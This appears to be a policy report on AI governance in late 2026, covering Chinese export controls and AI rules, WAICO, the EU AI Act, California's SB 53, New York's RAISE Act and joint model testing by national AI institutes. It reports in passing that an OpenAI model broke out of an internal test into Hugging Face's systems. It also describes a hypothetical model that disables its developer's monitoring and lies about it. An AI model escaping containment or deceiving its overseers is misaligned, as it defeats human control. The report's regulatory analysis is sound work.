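On paper, the rules gave Beijing a say over materials for the most advanced chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea. Enforcing them would have been hard, because customs officers cannot see where 0.1% of a magnet's value came from. The ministry would have had to rely on exporters' paperwork and their fear of losing Chinese supplies. The provisions on foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December 2025, but China suspended the whole package in November, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea.

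### What the truce suspends

China suspended the October package and the near-ban on minerals for a year, then extended both suspensions by two months in November 2026.

| Chinese measure | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| General licence requirements for gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite | In force |
| Ban on dual-use exports to US military users (December 2024) | In force |
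| Near-ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for US buyers (December 2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| Rules on foreign-made rare-earth goods, rare-earth technology, five more rare earths, batteries and artificial diamonds (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The trade truce also runs out on 10 January. On 25 November Washington announced plans for new tariffs, including 20% on Chinese goods. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that China had suspended restrictions specific to the United States but had not dismantled its control system. World Journal's *對美出口關鍵礦產禁令 中宣布延長暫停期* (2026) also reports her point that the suspension does not cover dysprosium and terbium, which weapons makers need for magnets.

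Beijing's security justification fits some of these measures better than others. Beijing has never traded away the ban on sales to the American military, as one would expect if the ban is about security. The near-ban on gallium looks more like a bargaining tool, because Beijing eased it during the tariff truce, when gallium was just as useful to American weapons factories as before. Washington's decision to allow H20 chip sales to China for 15% of the revenue weakens its own security case in the same way.

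### The draft list of 23 AI technologies

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of technologies that Chinese companies may not export, or may export only under licence. Of the 40, 23 are AI technologies, according to the announcement in Xinhua's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026). Of these 23, the ministries would ban exports of six and require licences for 17, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

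The proposed bans cover AI that writes malicious code and alters it to escape detection, powerful agents for defence or critical infrastructure, and models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese data law. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the longer list of technologies needing a licence includes AI tools for finding software flaws, methods for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, and translation technology for China's minority languages. Designs for AI chips of 14 nanometres or finer would also need a licence.

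For the leading developers, the most important entry concerns the core technology of large models, including weights, source code, architecture and training methods. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model falls under it by passing any one of three thresholds:

- training compute of 10^26 operations or more;
- two trillion parameters or more;
- a place in the global top ten on measures such as overall performance, usage, safety or training efficiency.

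The first threshold would not have covered any models when the ministries proposed it. Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. The second threshold already covers four models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models.

The two measures diverge because of a design called mixture of experts, in which a model uses only a small share of its parameters to process each token, or word fragment. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token. Going by its name, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active at a time. It would need about 175 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, several times what most developers have reported using. A parameter threshold therefore suits Chinese models better, but a developer can stay below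 it by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters.

The top-ten test is vague because the draft doesn't name a ranking, and published rankings often disagree. It could also require a licence for a modest model that ranked ninth in the world for safety, which would make it harder to share the methods that other countries have most reason to want.

#### Beijing's reasons

The ministry's spokesperson said hostile groups could use some of these technologies to attack critical infrastructure, defence companies and government systems. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026) reports that the ministry also wanted to keep AI under human control and said it was not targeting any country.

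That reasoning fits the entry on malicious code but hardly explains the one on minority languages. According to ChinaTalk, many of the entries mainly protect intellectual property, which Xi treats as part of national security. It adds that recent additions to the catalogue mostly covered fields where other countries depend on China, such as rare-earth processing. In The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors similarly called the draft "more than routine maintenance" because it targets industries where China's advantage is growing.

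#### Open models and hosted models

Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers would be exempt. The exemption would cover the weights that most leading Chinese developers publish, but their training data and code, which they usually keep private, could still need a licence.

The ministry promises automatic licences for models that are not yet public but that a company is about to publish, with approval almost as soon as the company reports the release. Developers still have a reason to publish large models before the list is final, because the ministry could withdraw a promise of automatic approval more easily than an exemption.

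The ministry would not require a licence when foreigners use a restricted model through an app, website or programming interface. Installing the model on a customer's servers abroad would count as an export. A Chinese company that installs it on its own cloud abroad may be able to get an automatic licence.

#### Registration before the list is final

The list was still a draft in mid-November 2026, but the announcement also set a registration requirement that took effect immediately. Until the final list is in force, companies must register with the ministry before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let a foreign owner take control of it. The requirement also covers deals already under way, and the ministry can add other cases. ChinaTalk found no precedent for the requirement in earlier revisions of the list and expects the ministry to use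 the data to decide what to license.

The duty on changes of control follows a dispute over Manus, a Chinese AI agent company that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy the company in December 2025, but Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. They could now challenge a similar sale on export-control grounds, even if the company had left China.

Registration has not stopped releases so far. ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, citing an outlet of the state broadcaster, reports that within a week DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. Both companies are prominent and the account comes from state media, so their experience may not be typical.

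The ministry did not consult for as long on robots. On 30 November it announced that exports of certain legged robots and their software, including systems for training their models, would require licences from 29 December. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国对部分腿式机器人及相关软件技术实施出口管制* lists the limits, which include a top speed of 20 kilometres an hour.

### How the draft compares with US practice

The draft uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights. BIS removed that control a month after China proposed its own. If the ministries adopt the draft, China, unlike the United States, will generally require a licence to export the weights of its leading models.

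The two governments differ most on hosted models. The US Commerce Department's June order on Anthropic treated foreigners' use of these models as an export. The Chinese ministry considers whether the restricted technology itself moves abroad, which is closer to BIS's older advice on remote computing. That approach is also convenient for Chinese companies that want foreign customers.

American controls mostly keep a rival from buying hardware that it can't yet make, while the Chinese draft mostly keeps know-how from leaving the country. Both governments describe their controls as security measures, and both have mixed them with trade policy. Like the American controls, the draft sets no safety requirements, so a Chinese company could build a malicious-code generator, keep it in China and do just as much damage with it.

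### Safety rules for AI services in China

China has had binding domestic rules on AI services for longer than most countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) describes regulations on recommendation algorithms in 2021, synthetic media in 2022 and generative AI in 2023, and identifies control of information as a central goal.

Since August 2023, anyone who offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to register its algorithm and carry out a security assessment. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, oversees this. These rules cover nearly every general chatbot, so China requires a check before release, which the United States has so far only requested.

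The check mostly covers what a model says. A 2024 technical document that guides the assessments lists 31 risks, including challenges to socialist values, discrimination and copyright infringement. Testers ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it shouldn't answer, and no more than 5% of a set that it should. A pass rate makes sense for offensive text, where a few failures do limited harm, but it is a poor measure of whether a model withholds instructions for making a biological weapon, because an attacker needs only one useful answer.

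Since September 2025, China has required providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video with a label people can notice and a hidden one in the file's metadata. This helps against fraud and fake news but has little to do with whether anyone can control the model.

More rules followed in 2026. On 3 April, ten government agencies issued trial measures on ethics review, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. The measures build on a system in which institutions mainly review their own research. Rules on AI services that imitate people had a quicker effect. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that some large platforms suspended their role-play characters while they reviewed the requirements.

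#### Loss of human control

Chinese official documents discuss loss of control over AI directly, but most of those that do are not binding. One is the AI Safety Governance Framework, guidance that a national standards committee first published in 2024. Its second version, published in September 2025, makes preventing loss of control one of its principles and warns that AI could escape human oversight or help with weapons of mass destruction. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024.

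Binding law contains much less on the subject. A new Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law requires the state to strengthen risk prevention and safety supervision for AI, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that the article sets no detailed duties for companies. The legislature's plans for 2025 and 2026 include a general AI law, but there is no official draft. The closest thing to a binding duty is in research ethics rules from 2023, which require outside experts to conduct a second review of research on highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger safety or health.

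The generative AI rules also exempt models that a developer doesn't offer to the public in China. If a Chinese model broke out of an internal test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, registration would not have required anyone to examine it beforehand.

China could close part of this gap quickly. Companies already need the CAC's approval to launch a chatbot, so the regulator could add tests for hacking or deception to that process. It would need different expertise, since its experience is in judging content. It would also need political backing, and the leadership wants faster adoption as well as safety. A State Council meeting called for both on the day the ministries published the export draft, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国常会：加强风险研判评估 守牢AI安全底线*.

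### The World AI Cooperation Organisation

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. It is an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. Its stated aims include advancing international cooperation and governance and keeping AI safe, fair and beneficial (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*).

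WAICO's practical work will probably centre on training, shared technology and common standards. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, but as a Chinese pledge outside WAICO's budget. The draft export rules offer members a more concrete benefit, as the ministry says they will ease exports of technology that members need for training, sharing technology or writing rules together. None of the announced aims involves inspecting developers or testing their models.

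Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* lists all the members. Ten are African, including South Africa, Kenya and Ethiopia. Others include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Malaysia, Brazil and four Central Asian states. The United States, Japan, India, Britain and all European Union countries are absent.

Supporters see WAICO as a way for poorer countries to influence a technology that others build. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing and said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The complaint is reasonable, because Zambia's government, for example, has little say over models built in California or Hangzhou, and few countries can pay to help write technical standards.

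China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), drawing on the Chinese outlet Caixin, describes WAICO as part of a push to shape technology governance outside the UN system. China hosts the organisation, is the only member with frontier developers, and can decide how easily other members get its technology. Members that adopt Chinese standards for data centres and models would then find it easier to buy Chinese systems, much as Washington hopes its export packages will tie countries to American systems.

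These views are compatible, because a poor country can gain training and a vote while China gains customers and allies. The smaller members' influence will depend on who funds the organisation and whether they can outvote China on a standard. An early sign of that influence would be a WAICO safety standard that Chinese developers found inconvenient.

Xi's speech in Shanghai the day after the signing was also aimed at Washington. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that he called for AI to stay under human control and opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI. Three months later, his government cited national security as the reason for its draft AI list. American policy may still help him recruit members for WAICO. In November, BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, all of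 which had joined WAICO by then.

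## Binding safety laws in the EU and US states

The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law that binds the developers of frontier models. The EU's duties on these developers have applied since August 2025 and California's since January 2026, while New York's start on 1 January 2027. All three laws require developers to plan for severe risks and report the worst failures, but they differ on which failures must be reported. Only the EU law lets a regulator take a model off the market.

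### Models with systemic risk under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). These companies must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, developers who release a model openly under a free licence can skip the documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk.

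Systemic risk is the risk of widespread harm, for example to public health or security, from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. It can then try to show that the model is less dangerous than its training compute suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

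The EU AI Act's *Article 55* gives developers of these models four further duties:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale or use;
- report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

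The Act leaves open which tests a developer must run and how much risk is too much.

### The code of practice and its signatories

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), drafted by independent experts, fills in much of the detail (GPAI is general-purpose AI). A developer that signs its safety chapter must write a framework for managing risks from weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It must also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. The developer must send the AI Office a report on the model and its risks before putting the model on the market, as the Dutch organisation ALLAI explains in its *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

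Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral were among the first companies to sign, in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty. The Commission's first list of signatories included no major Chinese developer. Companies that don't sign are still bound by the Act and must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

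Signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk, as companies do under the voluntary US accord, but the AI Office sees the criteria and the evidence and can challenge both. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms that following a code does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act.

### The 2026 amendments and the Commission's powers

That regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It mainly delayed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The technical standards and many of the national authorities were not ready. The regulation did not delay the duties on frontier models.

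The amendments also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems whose maker developed the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. ChatGPT is an example, since OpenAI makes both the service and its models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also lists new prohibitions, including one on AI that produces sexual images of real people without their consent.

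On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, a year after the rules began to apply. It can demand information and access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

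*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission can evaluate an AI model. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, its source code and the same access the developer's own employees have, and it can appoint independent experts to run the tests. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record the evaluators' work, because a developer who saw the test questions could train the model to answer them well.

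The Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if it has preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage. The US Commerce Department's June order took Anthropic's models off the market just as abruptly, but Anthropic could not learn from any published safety rule what it had done wrong. A European developer facing a fine also gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's findings and may see the file.

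### California's SB 53

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which he signed that September, is less strict and relies mainly on disclosure.

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. The 10,000 H100s that could reach the EU threshold in about 29 days would need almost ten months to reach California's. The largest Chinese training runs are above the EU's threshold but well below California's.

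Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework that describes how they identify dangerous capabilities, reduce risks, use outside evaluators and secure unreleased weights. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. The law covers "catastrophic" risks, in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The model could contribute by giving expert help with a weapon, carrying out a cyber attack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

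The law requires a developer to follow its own published framework but sets no minimum standard for what the framework must promise. A company could therefore comply by publishing weak limits and following them. It could also weaken a strong framework, provided it published the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

Only the state attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. For a company that barely counts as large, that is 0.2% of annual revenue. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Smaller companies that train a model above the threshold must also report incidents, but the penalty clause applies only to large companies, so a well-funded start-up with little revenue could fail to report incidents without risking this penalty.

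The whistleblower provisions may matter more than the fines. The law bars developers from retaliating against employees who work on critical safety risks and report a serious danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous internal channel. The law gives California no power to inspect models, so the state depends heavily on people inside the company to reveal that a published risk assessment is wrong.

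### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments copied much of the text of California's SB 53. The two laws use the same compute and revenue thresholds. They also have nearly the same scope, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. California's law has no such limit and may reach developers based elsewhere, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

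The final version of New York's RAISE Act drops the original proposals to require outside audits and protect whistleblowers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. But it keeps a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's law, and New York is setting up a dedicated regulator, which California lacks.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* places this regulator, a new office, inside the Department of Financial Services. Large developers must register with the office, name their main owners and share the cost of running it. A company that fails to register can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. More serious breaches, such as failing to report an incident or breaking the company's own framework, carry a maximum penalty of $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The office can also write new reporting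 rules, so it may be able to fill gaps in the law without new legislation.

### Federal attempts to replace the state laws

Congress could override both laws, and some members have tried to block state AI rules without a federal law to replace them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so whether these laws survive depends on Congress and the courts.

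MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back*, describes a draft House bill, the "Great American AI Act", that would generally have models reviewed before release. He attributes the same approach to several state laws, but this overstates the laws in California and New York, neither of which requires state officials to examine a model before release. In September 2026 Mondaq judged that federal regulation remained unlikely, particularly since the government had set up voluntary testing. Unless Congress or a court intervenes, California's law will stay in force and New York's will take effect on schedule.

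Both states can designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as their own, and a developer can then choose to follow it instead of the state rule. This is mutual recognition within one country. The federal text doesn't have to be binding, because a developer that chooses to follow designated federal guidance breaks state law if it then departs from that guidance.

California's law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A defence contract that forbade a developer to disclose an incident might therefore override the developer's duty to report it to the state.

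### One break-in under three laws

Suppose a developer finds that a model it sells in Europe and the United States has gained unauthorised access to another company's systems. Nobody was hurt, the damage was small and the model did not deceive its developer.

Under the EU code, a signatory must report a "serious cybersecurity breach" within five days of learning, or having good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. Other developers have only the Act to follow, which sets no deadline in days. They could also argue that the break-in was not a "serious incident", which the Act defines as one involving death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. In draft guidance on high-risk systems, the European Commission (2025) stressed that lesser incidents need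 no report. Developers would find it harder to argue that the incident was minor if the model had copied customers' personal data.

In California and New York the developer would probably not have to report anything. Their shared definition of a "critical safety incident" has four branches:

- access to a frontier model's own weights, or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
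- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

A bare break-in at an outside company fits none of these.

| Law | Must the developer report this break-in? | To whom | Deadline for a reportable incident |
|---|---|---|---|
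| EU AI Act, signatory of the code | Yes, if the breach is serious | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 5 days for a cyber breach |
| EU AI Act, other developers | Only if it meets the Act's definition | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
| California SB 53 | Probably not | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Probably not | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

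Suppose the model also disabled its developer's monitoring and lied about it, in a way that met the states' test for deception. If the developer established this at 9 am on Monday 1 March 2027, it would have to tell New York by 9 am on Thursday. A signatory's report to the AI Office would be due by Saturday, and the report to California by 16 March. New York's reporting period can also start earlier, as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. This makes it harder to delay reporting by prolonging an internal investigation.

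If the incident then put lives at imminent risk, for example because the outside company ran hospital equipment, both states would require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The states are stricter here than the EU, where signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

The EU reports are also more informative. A signatory's first report describes the chain of events, the harm and the planned response. The signatory must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report analysing the causes within 60 days of resolving it. The states ask for little more than a date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies.

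The gap is even larger for theft of the model's weights. The code treats it as a serious breach that must be reported within five days, but California and New York require a report only if someone is killed or injured. California's whistleblower chapter uses a broader definition that includes property damage, so a safety employee there could have legal protection for disclosing a theft that the company had no duty to report.

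### Models that never leave the company

The example assumed that the model was on sale, but OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

The EU AI Act's duties depend on a model being placed on the market, and the Act excludes research, testing and development before that point. Stijn Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, argues that accidents in controlled test environments may therefore fall outside the rules. Against this reading, Article 55 mentions risks from a model's development, and Recital 115 calls for a report when "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident. But a recital only helps to interpret a law and cannot override an exclusion in its articles.

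The two readings are consistent if a developer becomes responsible for a model's development once it sells that model in the EU. The code also counts versions with few or no safeguards as part of the same model, so a signatory probably has to report a break-in by a test version without safeguards if the model is already on sale. The gap remains for a new, unreleased model, which the AI Office might never hear about if the company kept it for its own research.

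In California and New York, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model above the threshold. A large developer's framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight, and must explain how the company reviews those risks before using a model extensively in-house. The company must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. It can propose another reasonable schedule, but in New York the new office must approve it.

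The states' duties therefore begin earlier than the EU's, but the states require incident reports only in much more serious cases. If an unreleased model broke into another company's computer systems but injured nobody, the EU's duties might not apply because the model was not on the market, and the states' reporting duty might not apply because the harm was too small. A state might still learn of the break-in from a quarterly summary, but only if the developer included it in an assessment of catastrophic risk.

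### How far national rules overlap

Digital Policy Alert, a group that tracks digital regulation, has counted 935 requirements in 84 AI laws and regulations across 19 jurisdictions, or about 11 per law and 49 per jurisdiction. These totals don't show how much the requirements overlap. A company active in all 19 jurisdictions could comply with one programme if each imposed the same 49 requirements, but might face 935 separate duties if none overlapped.

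The laws of the EU and the two states are a small sample, but they show why counting laws can mislead. California's and New York's laws count as two, but a developer can satisfy most of both with one safety framework. Under either law, developers can also use a system card, the technical report they already publish with a new model, as the transparency report if it contains the required information. The EU code includes many of the same assessments. Other laws overlap less with these; China's chatbot rules, for example, mostly concern the content of a model's output.

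For a company with $500 million in revenue, writing similar documents for three regulators is a modest expense. Differences in incident reporting are a bigger problem because they matter during a crisis. Engineers trying to contain a model would need lawyers to help decide whether the event was "serious" under EU law and "critical" under California law, and a mistake could bring a penalty. The differences also create loopholes. A developer can train a model just below a threshold, or delay its European release while using it elsewhere. Because withholding a product from Europe loses sales, the incentive to delay is strongest for models that are valuable mainly for use inside the company.

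The same variety could help governments find out what works. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, argue that distributed governance can respond to the pace of AI, and recommend expanding it rather than consolidating it. New York, for example, amended its law to adopt California's definitions but kept a deadline of 72 hours instead of California's 15 days. If New York gets useful warnings sooner without many corrections, California can adopt the shorter deadline.

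However, the states can learn from such an experiment only if they have incidents to compare. Both will publish only anonymised and aggregated information, California from January 2027 and New York a year later. They define incidents so narrowly that there may be no reports, which could mean either that the models were safe or that the law didn't cover most of what went wrong. Comparing either state with the EU is harder still, because the EU's definition is broader.

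By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, taking international standards into account. Such changes could bring the state's threshold closer to the EU's. This review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, but from 2028 New York's new office can recommend changes to any part of that state's law.

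## Joint testing by national AI institutes

The EU, California and New York use training compute to decide which models to regulate, partly because governments have no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is. National AI institutes are trying to develop one. They test models for their own governments, and since November 2024 some of them have also run tests together to learn how to make their results comparable. This joint testing is the closest governments have come to a common technical standard for AI safety, but most of the institutes cannot require a developer to hand over a model.

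### From safety to security and standards

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit. The British institute grew out of a taskforce the government had set up earlier that year. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that it had about 100 employees by May 2026, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. The American institute belongs to the Commerce Department. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to new models before and after release, according to Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government*.

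Both governments took "safety" out of their institutes' names in 2025. In February the British institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI). The government said the institute would not deal with free speech or decide what counts as bias, and gave it a new team on criminal misuse. UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a ministerial statement, put national security and crime at the centre of the institute's work. But the institute had been testing models for hacking and weapons knowledge from the start, and it kept working on loss of control over AI. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to Parliament that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

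The American change went further. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He asked it to develop voluntary standards, test for demonstrable risks such as cyber attacks, assess foreign AI systems and protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation. That last task makes it harder for CAISI to work with governments that want common rules.

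CAISI soon published several comparisons of Chinese and American models. It judged Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, to be the most capable Chinese model at the time but behind the leading American models. CAISI also kept testing American models. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated its two older agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

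A month later, President Trump's executive order on voluntary testing gave the National Security Agency a leading role. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that some officials thought the order gave CAISI's work to a new group, and that it was unclear whether CAISI could still publish its findings. CAISI published at least one more assessment of a Chinese model in July.

### A network without powers

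The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name may have made it easier to keep everyone in, because governments that disagree about regulation can still agree on how to measure something. It also implies a smaller commitment, since two governments can accept the same measurement and set very different limits.

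The network is not based on a treaty and cannot require anyone to provide a model. It has no known budget of its own, and members largely pay for their own staff and tests. At the first meeting, governments and foundations pledged about $11 million for research on AI-generated content, but this was for separate research programmes. Members also have different powers at home. AISI and CAISI depend on developers' agreement for access, while the EU's AI Office can demand it.

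China signed the declaration at Bletchley Park but is not a member. Membership would be difficult for both sides, because a good hacking test shows how to attack a computer network, and its results reveal what a country's best models can do. AISI also works with Britain's national security agencies, so Beijing would be wary of sharing much with it.

Some Chinese researchers want comparable tests. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written mainly by researchers in Beijing with a co-lead from the University of Cambridge, puts coordinated evaluation first among its proposals for cooperation. Staff from Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and other Chinese companies contributed. It also assesses 24 countries and finds most weaker in testing and verification than in setting up institutions. The document does not represent any government's position. A Chinese company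 that supports common methods might still refuse to let a foreign institute examine an unreleased model.

### Three joint exercises

The network ran three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025.

| Published | Led by | Models | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, UK, Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, unsupported claims about a given text, and several languages |
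| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, UK | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages |
| July 2025 | UK, Singapore, Japan | Open-weight and closed models | Agents: data leaks, fraud and hacking |

The first joint test was a pilot on a single model. In the second, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) examined whether results changed with the language, and whether an AI model could grade the answers as well as people could. Its members translated more than 6,000 prompts into languages that included Mandarin, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts tested whether the models would help with violent and non-violent crime or violate privacy or copyright, and whether they could be jailbroken.

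The models' safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, and the size of the difference depended on the type of harm. The AI grader's reliability also varied by language. If a laboratory used only that grader and found more unsafe answers in Telugu than in French, it could not tell whether the model was less safe in Telugu or the grader was less accurate in that language. Translation was another problem because a question about forging an American identity document may make little sense to someone in Kenya.

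The third exercise tested agents, which plan and carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking. Three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). AISI says the aim was to refine the science of testing agents. The participants concentrated on problems with the tests and did not try to rank the models, so the exercise does little to show which model is safer.

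The United States is not among the participants listed for the second and third exercises in two reports from Australia's Department of Industry, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) and *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). All nine other members of the network took part. China is not in the network, so neither of the two countries that build nearly all frontier models helped to develop these methods.

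### Why small choices change a score

Anyone with a datasheet can calculate a chip's total processing performance (TPP) and get the same number, whereas a model's test score depends much more on who runs the test and how.

Even a multiple-choice test can give the same model very different scores depending on how it is run. In June 2023 the company Hugging Face compared three versions of a popular test of general knowledge. All three used the same questions, but Meta's LLaMA 65B model scored about 64% on two versions and 49% on the third. The first two checked which letter (A, B, C or D) the model rated most probable, while the third compared the probabilities it assigned to the full text of each answer. The prompts also differed slightly. A rule that applied to models scoring above 60% would have covered LLaMA under two versions of the test but not the third.

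Testing agents involves many more choices, such as which tools the agent gets, how many times it may try, and how much text it may produce while working. AISI researchers found in early 2026 that raising the text limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved models' results on simulated network attacks by up to 59%. A tester with a small budget might choose the lower limit and, in good faith, report that the model is much less dangerous than it would be with the higher limit, which a well-funded attacker would use.

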